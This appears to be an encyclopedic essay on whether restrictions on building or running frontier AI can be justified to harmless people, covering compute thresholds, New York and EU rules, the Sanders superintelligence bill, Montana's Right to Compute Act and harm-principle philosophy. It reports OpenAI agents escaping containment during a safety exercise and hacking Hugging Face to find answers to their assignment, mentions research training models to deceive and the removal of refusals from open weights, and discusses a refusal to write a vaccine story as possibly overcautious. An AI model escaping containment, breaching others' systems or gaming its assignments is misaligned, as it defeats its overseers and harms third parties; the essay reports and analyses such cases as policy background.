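# Justifying restrictions on who may develop or run frontier AI systems

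## What is restricted, and who bears the burden

Restrictions on frontier AI are legal rules about who may build or operate the most capable AI systems, and on what terms. A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Several American states and the European Union have passed laws binding the companies that make these systems, and legislators in Washington and London have proposed banning some systems altogether. Supporters of these rules fear that a very capable system could be misused or operate outside anyone's control. But the rules also bind people who would never do any damage. Whether a state can justify that burden to them is a question for moral and legal philosophy, though the answer depends partly on technical facts.

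### How a frontier system comes to exist

The working part of a model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training. They start with arbitrary values, have the model predict the next fragment of a text, measure the error, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Software repeats this over trillions of fragments, and further training teaches the model to answer questions or write code. Running the model, also called inference, means using the finished weights to compute a reply to a request.

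Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Lawmakers measure it in chips or in total arithmetic operations, and 10²⁵ operations is a figure that recurs in their texts. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach that total, so a developer who wants to finish in a few months needs thousands of chips and the electricity to power them.

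The physical bulk of computing hardware makes restriction feasible. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the properties that make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Outsiders can detect a large data centre. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can withhold them, and their use is easy to measure and report. A few firms also dominate key steps in chip production, including design and the lithography that prints the circuits. A government that controls access to chips can see who is building what and influence who gets to build. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, go further, arguing that outsiders could verify and audit constraints on the whole process of development and deployment.

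Finished weights are much harder to control. A company that keeps them on its own servers and sells access can refuse a customer or shut the service down. A company can instead release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. On 1 December 2026 Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, unveiled an open-weight model called Ergo with 1.1 trillion parameters, or weights. Phillips reported in *Call Me A Radical* (2026) that he invited people to modify it, build it into commercial products and run it on their own hardware. At one byte per weight, Ergo would take up a little over a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running it takes far more expensive equipment than storing it, but far less equipment than training it. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot shut the model down, and a government that wanted to restrict it would have to deal with every holder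 of a copy.

### From registration to prohibition

The measures below are listed roughly from least to most restrictive, though a strict licensing requirement can stop more people than a generous cap.

- Registration obliges developers to make themselves known. From 1 January 2027, under New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file.
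- A licence makes official permission a condition of building or releasing a model. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, applies the phrase "de facto" licensing to the Trump administration's unpublished framework for frontier models.
- Vetted access leaves a system in operation but opens it only to approved users. Export controls can have this effect by sorting customers according to country, and it was under US export restrictions that Anthropic halted access to two models from 12 June to 1 July 2026, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*
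- A compute cap forbids training above a set number of operations. A bill now before Congress would halt work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, has drafted an international agreement that relies on a cap.
- A ban on publishing weights lets a developer build a model and sell access to it, but not give it away. The same bill comes near to this: companies would need government authorisation to distribute qualifying models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.
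- An outright ban forbids everyone to build a given kind of system. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal of September 2026, the source of that bill, would prohibit superintelligence permanently.

Registration places a light burden on developers. New York's disclosure statement gives the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and a developer that fails to file one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The duty falls on very few companies. According to a summary by the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. In the European Union, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" starting at 10²⁵ operations, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. The provider of such a model must notify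 the European Commission within two weeks. The European Commission's *Article 52* also allows the provider to argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no such risk.

A measure's official name may not show how much it burdens companies. Executive Order 14409, which underlies the American framework, rules out mandatory licensing before release. Yet by July, Hess (2026) was asking in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* whether the "voluntary" review was really voluntary. A company that is afraid to release a model without clearance bears much the same burden as one that needs a licence.

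Most of the stricter measures have been proposed but not enacted. In *United States*, Tam surveyed American law in late November 2026 and found that state statutes mainly require disclosure, incident reports and, in Illinois from 2028, independent audits. Congress had not passed bills for compulsory evaluations and shutdown powers.

### The Sanders proposal

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced his plan on 3 September 2026 with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act reached the Senate on 23 September and the House a day later. Both versions remain in committee. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) considered the proposal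 unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Sanders repeated his demand on the Senate floor on 2 December.

The bill's scope depends on its definition of superintelligence, which the sponsors changed within weeks. In an early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar defined it as any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition at introduction, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, required a system to exceed human performance across most domains, or to have the capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity. The later performance criterion is narrower because matching human performance is no longer enough.

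The bill would also impose a temporary pause alongside the permanent ban. Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system (train a finished model a little further for some purpose), or deploy one that had not yet been released. A licensing regime would then require companies to hold a federal charter and give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Developers would also have to submit plans before starting work and obtain final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

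The bill's broadest clause covers "precursor" traits, which are characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. It lists six, including the ability to automate AI research, deceive humans, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), points out that the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as automating research, and concludes that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. Casar's promise that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT" is evidence of what the sponsors intend, but a court would start with the text, which better supports Schlangen's reading.

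Penalties, modelled on laws against unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, run to 20 years in prison. They cover both deliberate violations and reckless ones, in which a person knowingly runs a serious risk without meaning any harm. Companies could lose their charters and their technology. A British private member's bill described by the law firm Pinsent Masons would also back a ban on superintelligent systems with criminal offences, though such bills very rarely become law.

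### Four kinds of people

Criminal law and liability mostly apply after somebody has caused harm or tried to, so they can single that person out. Advocates of licensing think that is too late for frontier AI. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance, bonds and damages all assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards, and that nobody can pay for a catastrophe. If that is right, the law has to apply beforehand, when the only basis for a restriction is the activity itself. Such a restriction covers everyone engaged in the activity, even though they differ a great deal from one another.

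The malicious user wants to do harm and sees the system as a tool for it, say for a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

An unwitting source of risk is someone who means no harm but has a system that may harm others through accident, theft or loss of control. OpenAI was in this position in July 2026. According to Axios, more than a thousand OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, to look for answers to their assignment.

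A harmless developer builds or alters systems without misusing them or endangering anyone. A harmless user only runs a system, usually through a paid service, and does nothing with it that could hurt others. The term "harmless party" covers both.

These differences matter morally, but officials often cannot see them. A malicious user has good reason to pose as a harmless one. Harmless developers and those who unwittingly create risk may not be able to tell which they are until something goes wrong, since both mean well and believe they have taken enough care. So the state cannot rely on a legal exception for harmless parties.

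Three invented people will help to keep the arguments concrete.

Marta is a computer scientist at a public university in Ohio who studies why language models deceive. She downloads open-weight models, trains copies to lie in controlled ways, and keeps them on machines with no internet connection.

Owen founded a twelve-person company in Oregon that adapts large published models for rural clinics. It publishes the altered weights for free and earns its income from support contracts.

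Dewi is a structural engineer in Surabaya, Indonesia. She pays for a monthly subscription to an American AI service, which she uses to check her load calculations, but she cannot vote in the United States.

New York's registration duty does not affect any of them. The Sanders pause would stop Marta and Owen from fine-tuning any model above the threshold, and the precursor clause might make Marta a criminal, because she trains her copies to deceive humans. Dewi would probably keep her current service but wait longer for its successor. An order like the one issued in June 2026 could end her access overnight.

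In this story, Marta and Dewi are harmless. Owen has good intentions and good customers, but any stranger can download his model's weights and retrain them for something else. Whether he is harmless or an unwitting source of risk depends on what other people do with copies he cannot take back.

### The problem of justification

What troubles people like these about a restriction can be put as a short argument.

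1. People have a claim to do what harms nobody.
2. A restriction on training or running frontier AI systems stops some people from doing just that.
3. Whoever stops people from doing what they have a claim to do owes them a justification.
4. So the state needs a justification for the restriction that it could give to those very people.

A claim in this sense holds unless stronger reasons override it, which is what philosophers mean by a prima facie right. The conclusion requires a reason that is true of Marta's and Dewi's situation and carries weight for someone who has done nothing wrong, but it does not require either of them to actually agree. Dewi is not dangerous, so the reason has to be that other people are and we cannot tell Dewi apart from them. That is true, but much of the dispute is about whether it is enough.

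One reply is to reject premise 1. On this view, people have strong claims to think, speak, inquire and earn a living, but no separate claim to any particular machine, and a state may regulate machines for ordinary reasons. Marta and Dewi can therefore object to the rule only to the extent that it damages Marta's research and Dewi's work.

There are two objections to Premise 2. Some philosophers hold that exposing others to a serious risk wrongs them even when no harm results, so much conduct that looks harmless is not. The other objection is that if nobody can keep a frontier system exclusive, direct it reliably or take it back, then holding one safely and privately may be impossible. Both objections apply strongly to Owen and less to Marta, whose machines are isolated, and it is hard to see how they apply to Dewi at all.

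Anyone who judges rules by their total effects will reject premise 3. They say that a restriction that prevents enough deaths does not also have to be justified to each person who loses by it. But this view sets no limit in principle on how much a few innocent people may have to bear for the rest.

Many defenders of restriction can accept the argument's premises and try to provide the justification its conclusion requires. They point to the harm that others would do, the modesty of the burden, or safeguards and compensation for those who bear it. Critics can accept the same four steps but deny that any of this justifies restricting a person who threatens no one. Philosophers who oppose gun bans have long made this argument about peaceful gun owners.

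## The claim to be left free to build and use AI

Marta, Owen and Dewi can object to a restriction only if they already had some claim to be left alone. Philosophers and legislators have based such a claim on a general presumption of liberty, on property, on free expression and inquiry, and on the usefulness of AI for exercising other rights. These grounds differ in strength and favour different people.

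### Having a right and having it overridden

People may disagree about what a right covers, how important it is, or whether something else outweighs it in a particular case. Robert Nozick, the American libertarian philosopher, wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that owning a knife entitles you to leave it where you like, except in another person's chest. A law against stabbing does not override the owner's property right, because that right never included stabbing people.

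How much a liberty weighs is a separate question. A parking ban outside someone's house takes away a real but light liberty, and smoother traffic is enough to justify it. Even a weighty right can be overridden. If firefighters break down a door to reach a fire in the next flat, the owner still had a right to the door, and most people think somebody owes him a new one.

So Marta may have a right to run her experiments even if the state would be justified in stopping her. A critic who gives strong reasons for stopping her has not shown that she lacks that right.

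### The presumption of liberty

Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, held in *Harm to Others* (1984) that people should be free by default and that anyone who coerces them needs a special justification. The reasoning is that acting on one's own judgement has value for anyone who can do it, and a prohibition takes some of that value away. If the reasons for and against a prohibition are equally strong, people should therefore be left free. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute applied this to computing in a newspaper article quoted in the Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026): "The government must justify restrictions, not the other way around." The essay *The Technology of Liberalism* adds the practical point that people who choose for themselves can use local information. For example, Dewi knows things that a regulator in Washington does not,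 such as which of her load calculations need a second look.

Probably the best reply is Ronald Dworkin's in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), which denies that there is any general right to liberty. When a city makes Lexington Avenue one-way, it takes some freedom from every driver, and the general interest is reason enough. On Dworkin's view, people have rights to particular liberties, such as speech, that matter for special reasons. Running a language model might be one of those liberties, or it might be more like driving up Lexington Avenue, which the city may restrict for the general interest.

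The presumption survives this reply in a weak form. The state must still give a reason for a restriction, but the presumption doesn't specify how good that reason must be. This would matter most where the evidence is thin, as it is for many forecasts about AI, but uncertainty about the facts doesn't mean that the arguments for and against a restriction are tied. If a system has a five per cent chance of causing a disaster, the state already has a reason to act, even if there is a presumption against restriction.

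### Property in one's machines

For Marta, the argument from property runs like this:

1. She, or her university on her behalf, owns the computers.
2. Owners may use what they own as they choose, so long as they violate nobody's rights.
3. Training a model on a machine with no internet connection violates nobody's rights.
4. So anyone who stops her infringes a property right.

One objection to step 3 is that imposing a risk can itself be a wrong, but step 2 has a more basic problem. States have always helped to decide what owners may do with their property, through zoning, building codes and rules on storing explosives. Few people think that owning dynamite settles whether someone may keep it in a flat. To know whether owning a computer includes the right to train a powerful model on it, we must already know whether people should be free to train such models.

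The argument also helps rather few people. Dewi owns a laptop, but the model she relies on runs on somebody else's servers, and she uses it under a contract that the company could decline to renew. Shareholders of the companies that own the data centres have the most property at stake in frontier AI.

### Expression, inquiry and code

American courts have accepted that computer code can be speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor challenged export rules that kept him from posting encryption programs on his website, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did regardless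 of the ideas it conveyed. Such a rule must serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it may not burden much more speech than necessary.

A limit on training compute looks like the DVD order because it is aimed at what a system could do, and it applies equally to a model trained on sermons and one trained on chemistry papers. Model weights are also further from speech than source code is. Programmers can read and learn from each other's source code, but nobody reads a trillion weights. Lee and Castro report in *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* that Idaho legislators tried a broader argument, in a bill that would have recognised computation itself as protected expression. That is too broad to be useful, because it would also cover the computation in a missile's guidance system.

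The free-expression objection is stronger when it is based on what people write with AI systems than when it is based on code. TIME's *The Future of Censorship Is AI-Generated* describes the fear of a word processor that will not let its owner criticise or even analyse a topic someone has deemed harmful. If a state ordered companies to build in such refusals, it would be restricting expression because of its content, and the objection would be very strong. The objection is much weaker against a rule that keeps a model off the market for reasons unrelated to what people write with it, because they can still say the same things by other means.

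Marta's best argument appeals to freedom of inquiry. Nita Farahany, an American legal scholar, defends a "cognitive liberty" that draws on John Stuart Mill's view that liberty is necessary for moral progress and John Locke's view that people own and govern themselves. If the state forbids Marta to train deceptive models, it also prevents her from learning from them, and some of what she learned might make AI safer. The usual reply is that a right to inquire has never included a right to use every method. Biologists need permission to work with dangerous pathogens, and nobody may experiment on people without their consent. This seems right, but the pathogen example supports requiring a permit rather than imposing a ban. Biologists who satisfy the authorities can continue their work, whereas under the Sanders pause Marta could not apply to anyone until the new department had written its rules.

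### AI as a means to other rights

The last ground does not require any right to AI as such.

1. People have a right to earn a living independently.
2. For some of them, AI is an important means of doing so.
3. Whoever has a right to an end has some claim against interference with important means to it.
4. So those people have a claim against interference with their use of AI.

Philosophers call this a derivative right, meaning one held because it protects or serves a more basic right. A well-known defence of gun ownership derives the right to own a gun from the right to self-defence in the same way. *The Right to Compute*, an essay in favour of Montana's law on the subject, makes a similar case when it describes AI systems as research assistants, tools for speech and a source of new small businesses.

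If a right to use AI derives from the right to earn a living, it is only as strong as a person's need for AI in their work. Dewi checked her load calculations with ordinary engineering software before she subscribed to an AI service, and could do so again, more slowly. Owen's need is greater, because his whole business is altering large models, and a ban would force him to use smaller ones or find other work. The best reply to Owen is that the right to earn a living entitles people to adequate means, not to the best ones. A haulier may have to stop using a lorry that fails its brake test, even if the repair leaves him badly short of money that month.

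What counts as adequate depends on what everybody else has. If all engineers lost access to a model, Dewi would be slower but no less employable. If only engineers outside the United States lost it, her American competitors would finish sooner and charge less. So an uneven restriction, such as an export control, can burden her livelihood more than a stricter one that applies to everybody.

### Mills on the price of freedom

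*Technology, liberty, and guardrails* (Mills 2024) makes the most direct philosophical case for tolerating misuse. It discusses guardrails, the restrictions that technology companies build into their products to prevent misuse. Mills grants that there can be excellent reasons for guardrails and that they are sometimes obligatory. But he thinks that if developers could impose any guardrail they liked, they would not be respecting their users' freedom. He would allow guardrails only to prevent accidental misuse or, by proportionate means, to prevent people from violating the rights of others. He accepts that people will then misuse some technologies, and considers this a drawback of liberty that we have excellent reasons to accept.

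The Tang Institute's *Moral Guardrails in ChatGPT*, a report on an earlier talk by Mills, describes two refusals that show where the line would fall. ChatGPT at that time would not help a user make an explosive device, and it would not write a story in which the covid vaccine caused major health problems. Bombing people violates their rights, so Mills's second purpose covers the refusal to help make a bomb. Writing a story, even a foolish one, does not in itself violate anyone's rights, so refusing to write the vaccine story looks much harder to defend on his terms.

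His argument is about companies, and it does not apply straightforwardly to states. A company that declines to offer a feature leaves its customers free to look elsewhere, while a state that bans the feature can send people to prison. That suggests states should meet at least as strict a standard. But part of what is troubling about guardrails is that private firms decide what millions of people may do with a tool, whereas a legislature answers to voters.

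It is harder to say whether the argument holds when a single misuse could kill very many people. Suppose that 100 million people use a model, that one in a million of them wants to commit mass murder, and that the model's help gives each of these hundred people a one per cent chance of succeeding. We should then expect one successful attack. We could accept one success by a petty swindler for the sake of everyone else's freedom, but no one could reasonably accept a hundred thousand deaths on the same grounds.

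Mills's principle can accommodate this, since murder violates rights and a graver threat makes stronger measures proportionate. His relaxed attitude to misuse does not apply here, because it makes sense only when each misuse does limited damage. But if the imagined harm is large enough, almost any restriction looks proportionate, and the principle no longer protects anyone. Preventing that requires asking how likely the harm is and how much a given restriction would reduce it.

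Even then, the argument first supports a narrow guardrail. Dewi loses nothing if a model refuses to help with pathogens. Justifying controls on who may use a model at all requires the further premise that narrow guardrails fail. That premise is plausible for Owen's models, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. In *Protecting society from AI misuse*, Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel (2025) go further than Mills seems to, arguing that some misuse will warrant targeted restrictions, which may include controls on who can access certain types of model and what people use them for.

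### Montana's Right to Compute Act

The Montana Legislature put the arguments from property and expression into a statute, the *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which Governor Greg Gianforte signed on 16 April 2025. Its findings derive a fundamental right to own and use "technological tools, including computational resources" from the property and free-expression clauses of the state constitution. The Act's definition of computational resources covers hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, as well as analogue tools.

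In Montana, state and local government may restrict private ownership or use of these tools for "lawful purposes" only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is close to strict scrutiny, the toughest test American courts apply, which they normally reserve for cases such as censorship and racial classification. Most economic laws face only rational-basis review, under which a law stands if a judge can think of any legitimate reason for it. *The Right to Compute* compares a judge applying this test to a vice president who upholds a manager's order to handwrite all sales letters by inventing reasons the manager never gave. Montana officials would have to supply the reason themselves and show that no milder restriction would work.

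The right covers only "lawful purposes." The phrase is most sensibly read as referring to what the person is using the computer for. Fraud is an unlawful purpose whatever tool the fraudster uses, while studying deception in language models is a lawful one. If the phrase instead excluded any use of AI that the law prohibits, a county could defeat the right by banning home use of AI.

Another phrase is harder to interpret. The operative section refers to government actions that restrict computing, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". This could mean that every such restriction infringes those rights, or that the test applies only to restrictions that do. On the second reading, a challenger would have to prove the infringement first, and the statute would add much less to her existing constitutional rights. The findings repeat the test without that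 phrase, which favours the broader reading. On either reading, the reference to citizens would weaken Dewi's case.

A compelling interest is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that cannot be achieved by less restrictive means. The legislature gave four examples:

- making sure that critical infrastructure run by AI has a risk management policy;
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
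- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and similar material;
- stopping nuisances caused by data centres.

The list does not include catastrophe, but it is not exhaustive, and the preamble notes that industry leaders themselves see a high risk to public health and safety in some uses of powerful computing. A judge would almost certainly find preventing mass death compelling. The dispute would be over whether a measure was "demonstrably necessary", because officials would have to demonstrate the need to guard against something that has never happened.

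A city ordinance against running open-weight models at home would almost certainly fail this test, while a state agency's requirement that large developers file their names and addresses would probably pass. Pauses on data-centre construction are harder to judge. The New Republic's *If America Doesn't Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?* describes two from the summer of 2026: a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale centres in New York, and one in Texas that lasts until regulators have audited the state's data centres. Officials who wanted such a pause in Montana would have to explain why limits on noise, water and electricity use at each site were not enough.

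The Act cannot limit federal law and expressly disclaims any effect on it. It would not have helped anyone against the export restrictions of June 2026, and it would not protect a Montanan from the Sanders bill. It also does not bind private companies, which may still refuse a customer. Its definition of "government actions" includes state laws, but a later legislature can repeal or contradict the Act because it is an ordinary statute. The Act most constrains cities, counties and agencies, which have no such power. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) places the Act in a chapter on state agency actions affecting private property.

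The law Montana passed requires those who let AI control critical infrastructure to develop a reasonable risk management policy, and allows them to do so after the system is in use. It does not require them to keep a mechanism by which humans can take back control of AI systems, although Lee and Castro, and also the Mackinac Center, say it does.

Montana appears to be the only state with such a law. New Hampshire came closest to following. Its House passed a similar bill on 11 March 2026, but the Senate sent it to interim study in May, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records that it did not become law. The House had already rejected a state constitutional amendment in January, which would have bound the legislature as well, after a committee voted 17 to 0 against it, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relating to the right to compute* (2025). In Ohio a House committee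 approved a bill in June 2026, but the full House had not passed it by August. Virginia's legislators postponed theirs to another session, South Carolina's was still in committee in March, and Idaho's failed in committee. Meanwhile many states were moving towards restricting data centres. A consultant quoted in ITPro's *‘A handful of bad actors have done real damage here’* counted New Hampshire's governor among three who announced pauses or refusals in one week of September 2026.

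### Whom the right protects

Critics say these laws mainly protect companies. In Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026), Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, which tracks state laws that override local ones, blames "corporate special interests" that she says want to build data centres and sell their products without limits. Much of the bills' wording comes from a model text by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts legislation for states to copy. Supporters' own arguments sometimes strengthen the criticism. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025) recommends the approach partly on the grounds that states that signal friendliness to innovation will compete better for data-centre projects.

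Ohio's bill supports the critics too. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would bind cities and state agencies but expressly excludes the legislature. It covers development and deployment as well as use and possession, so it offers Owen more than Montana's law does. But cities control land and nuisance through rules that mostly affect people building something large, and they rarely try to control what people do on their laptops.

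The objection is probably right about who would gain most, but it does not show that individuals lack the right. Newspaper owners gain from press freedom, but their readers also have an interest in it. Ordinary users may also gain from data centres. The New Republic points out that holding back construction restricts the supply of computing power and raises its price, perhaps until only large firms can afford it.

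Zellers also gives two different accounts of where the right stops. She says that one person's right ends where another's begins, as with bans on indoor smoking. This limits what the right covers, and most defenders of computing freedom would accept it. But she also says that the right to compute ends "when there are legitimate government reasons for regulating access to AI". If any legitimate reason is enough, the right gives almost no protection, and Marta's claim is no stronger than that of the drivers on Lexington Avenue. Montana's legislators made the opposite mistake by giving the same strong protection to everything from a slide rule to a data centre full of AI chips.

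### Using, altering and training

The liberties that frontier restrictions affect differ greatly in weight. The most widely shared is the liberty to use a model. People use these systems to write, study and work, so the arguments from expression and livelihood both apply directly to individuals. A ban on all use would be a heavy burden, but a ban on using only the newest model would be much lighter as long as last year's model remained available and could do most of the same tasks.

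Far fewer people alter models at home, but those who do may have more to lose. Marta cannot do her research through a paid service, because no company will let her train its model to lie. The argument from inquiry supports her claim and, since her machines are isolated, so does most of what is persuasive in the property argument. This liberty may well matter more to her than the liberty to use a chatbot does to most of its users. Owen shares some of her claim while he works on his own computers. But publishing the result gives strangers a tool, and to justify that he has to appeal to his livelihood and to the good his clinics get from the model.

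Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so a cap at New York's threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes away nothing that Marta, Owen or Dewi could have done on their own. The cap restricts companies, and because a company has no life of its own to lead, its claim to be left free must rest on the interests of the people behind it: investors who want a return, researchers who have built careers on this work, and customers waiting for the product. These interests are real, but most are economic interests that states regulate for ordinary reasons. The researchers' interest in inquiry is the exception, though they could also learn much of what they want to know from smaller models.

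This ranking would change if training became cheap. As methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so a government that wanted to hold capability down would have to keep lowering its cap until it applied to university laboratories and firms the size of Owen's. By then, the cap would take away a more important liberty.

Dewi's stake in frontier training is indirect. She has no right to have anyone build her a better model, so a cap on training takes away only her chance to buy one. For an engineer who already has a working tool, that is a small loss of liberty. Someone with a disease that a better model might help cure could lose a far greater benefit, but no more liberty than Dewi.

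## Forbidding harmless people because others would do harm

The most common reason for restricting Marta or Dewi is that officials cannot tell them apart from malicious users. Governments have long reasoned this way about poisons, guns and drugs, and philosophers of criminal law disagree about when such restrictions are fair. Their arguments concern deliberate misuse. Well-meaning developers who cause accidents raise a separate problem, because the danger comes from their own conduct.

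### Mill and the poison register

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that only harm to others, or the probability of it, can justify interfering with a person's liberty. In the last chapter he applies this principle to the sale of poisons. If people bought poison only to commit murder, he writes, the state would be right to ban it. But people also want it for innocent and useful purposes, and a restriction aimed at murderers affects them too.

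Mill considers how much each possible precaution would burden an honest buyer of poison. A warning label would not burden her, since she would want to know that the bottle contains poison. Always requiring a doctor's certificate would make poison expensive every time and sometimes impossible to get, and Mill rejects this rule. He prefers what Jeremy Bentham called "preappointed evidence", a record made at the time of a transaction in case someone needs it later. The seller would write down the time, the buyer's name and address, and the exact kind and quantity of poison, then ask what it was for and record the answer. A buyer with no prescription might also have to bring a witness. Parliament had already imposed similar rules on sellers of arsenic in 1851. Such rules delay an honest buyer by only a few minutes and require a poisoner to leave his name with the chemist.

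A company that sells access to a model can easily keep a register like this. Dewi already gives her provider a name and a card number. Owen could record who downloads his weights, but any of those people could pass copies to a hundred others who never appear on his list.

Mill's register also deters a poisoner only through fear of arrest, so it does little to stop one who expects to die or doesn't mind prison. Mill could accept that weakness because a poisoner with a bottle of arsenic kills a few people at most.

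Mill thought the state could act before a crime was committed. Anyone who saw a person evidently preparing a crime could step in, and a man once convicted of violence while drunk could be punished merely for getting drunk again. In both cases, the person restricted had shown some sign of being dangerous. Mill worried more about restricting people who had shown no such sign. He thought governments abuse preventive powers more readily than the power to punish, because almost anything people are free to do makes some crime easier.

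### Two harm principles

Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, find two harm principles in both Mill's text and Feinberg's, although Mill's followers usually speak of "the harm principle". The harmful conduct principle gives lawmakers good reason to criminalise a type of conduct if it wrongfully causes harm or creates a danger of it. The harm prevention principle gives them good reason to criminalise a type of conduct if doing so would efficiently prevent harm, whether or not the conduct itself is dangerous.

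Drink-driving shows how the harmful conduct principle differs from the harm prevention principle. Most drivers over the legal alcohol limit are dangerous, or at least risk being so. But suppose a driver has taken tests and knows that she still drives safely slightly above the limit. She endangers nobody, so the harmful conduct principle gives no reason to convict her. The harm prevention principle does, because a fixed limit deters more bad driving than a law that requires prosecutors to prove each driver was unfit. Duff and Marshall say the same of someone who keeps a gun without a licence and knows that she is as safe as any licence holder.

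Marta is in the same position. Her machines are offline and she doesn't intend to hurt anyone. Stopping her prevents harm only as part of a rule that also stops people who would do harm, and only the harm prevention principle allows that. Lawyers sometimes try to justify such a rule by calling the conduct it forbids "abstract endangerment". Duff and Marshall think this label is misleading for people like the safe driver, who doesn't endanger anyone, abstractly or otherwise. It is similarly misleading to call Marta's experiments "inherently dangerous" when people mean that somebody else's would be.

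Without limits, the harm prevention principle would justify a nightly curfew to prevent burglaries, a ban on private meetings to frustrate most conspiracies, and a ban on chemistry textbooks because some attackers learn from them. Feinberg's version has a partial safeguard, because it applies only if no other means would be equally effective without sacrificing more of other values. That rules out banning a model when a register of users would work just as well. If a ban would work slightly better than the register but sacrifice far more, lawmakers still have to weigh the extra protection against the extra sacrifice.

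Anyone considering a criminal ban should count the harm the ban itself would do. Edwards, in *Harm Principles* (2014), points out that a prohibition can damage the lives of people who never break it. They give up the forbidden activity, and some also give up similar lawful activities for fear of prosecution. If Congress banned training models to deceive, some researchers might drop studies of deception that the ban did not cover.

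### Answering for other people's choices

A remote harm follows from an act only if someone makes a further choice. If I leave a gun in my car and a thief takes it and shoots somebody, my carelessness contributed to the death, but the thief decided to fire. The fairness objection to restricting harmless people starts from this difference between contributing to a harm and deciding to cause it.

Andreas von Hirsch and Andrew Simester, two theorists of criminal law, developed the objection in *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011). As Ferzan explains in *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point* (2013), they start from the usual way of assessing a prohibition. Lawmakers estimate how grave and how likely the eventual harm is, weigh that against the value of the conduct and the loss of freedom, and check that the prohibition does not infringe rights such as privacy or free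 expression. Von Hirsch and Simester object that this makes liberty just one consideration among others, without settling how much it should count. They add that the state may make someone a criminal because of what others may do only if it is fair to impute the others' harm to her, that is, to treat it as her business. In their view, a statistical link between her conduct and another person's crime is not enough, because people are separate moral agents, each responsible for their own actions.

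They think "normative involvement" is enough. A person becomes involved in a crime by advocating it, by advising on how to commit it, or by supplying a thing whose core function is to do harm, such as a military flamethrower, which they say has no legitimate uses, unlike a car. In *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms*, Baker (2007) similarly requires that a person knowingly assist another's crime, intentionally encourage it or underwrite it. He is arguing against the "broken windows" theory of policing, which holds that police should clear beggars from the streets because begging supposedly leads robbers to think that nobody is watching. A beggar who sits quietly on the pavement has no part in the robbery, whatever the robber infers from his presence.

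Possession laws are a common way of punishing people before any harm occurs. In *The Diffusion of Criminal Responsibility*, Ashworth (2017) tests them against three basic principles of criminal law: people are responsible only for what they themselves do, an informed adult who makes a free choice is the cause of what follows from it, and nobody should be guilty without fault. Ashworth argues that many possession offences that require no proof of a further criminal intention violate all three.

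The precursor clause in the Sanders bill would forbid people to possess certain models, so it invites the same criticism. Its penalties apply only to deliberate or reckless violations, but someone could deliberately keep a forbidden model without wishing to hurt anyone. Two narrower offences are easier to defend: possessing a model with intent to misuse it, and failing to secure a dangerous one. Marta would commit neither, but Owen might well be guilty of the second because he publishes his weights for strangers to take.

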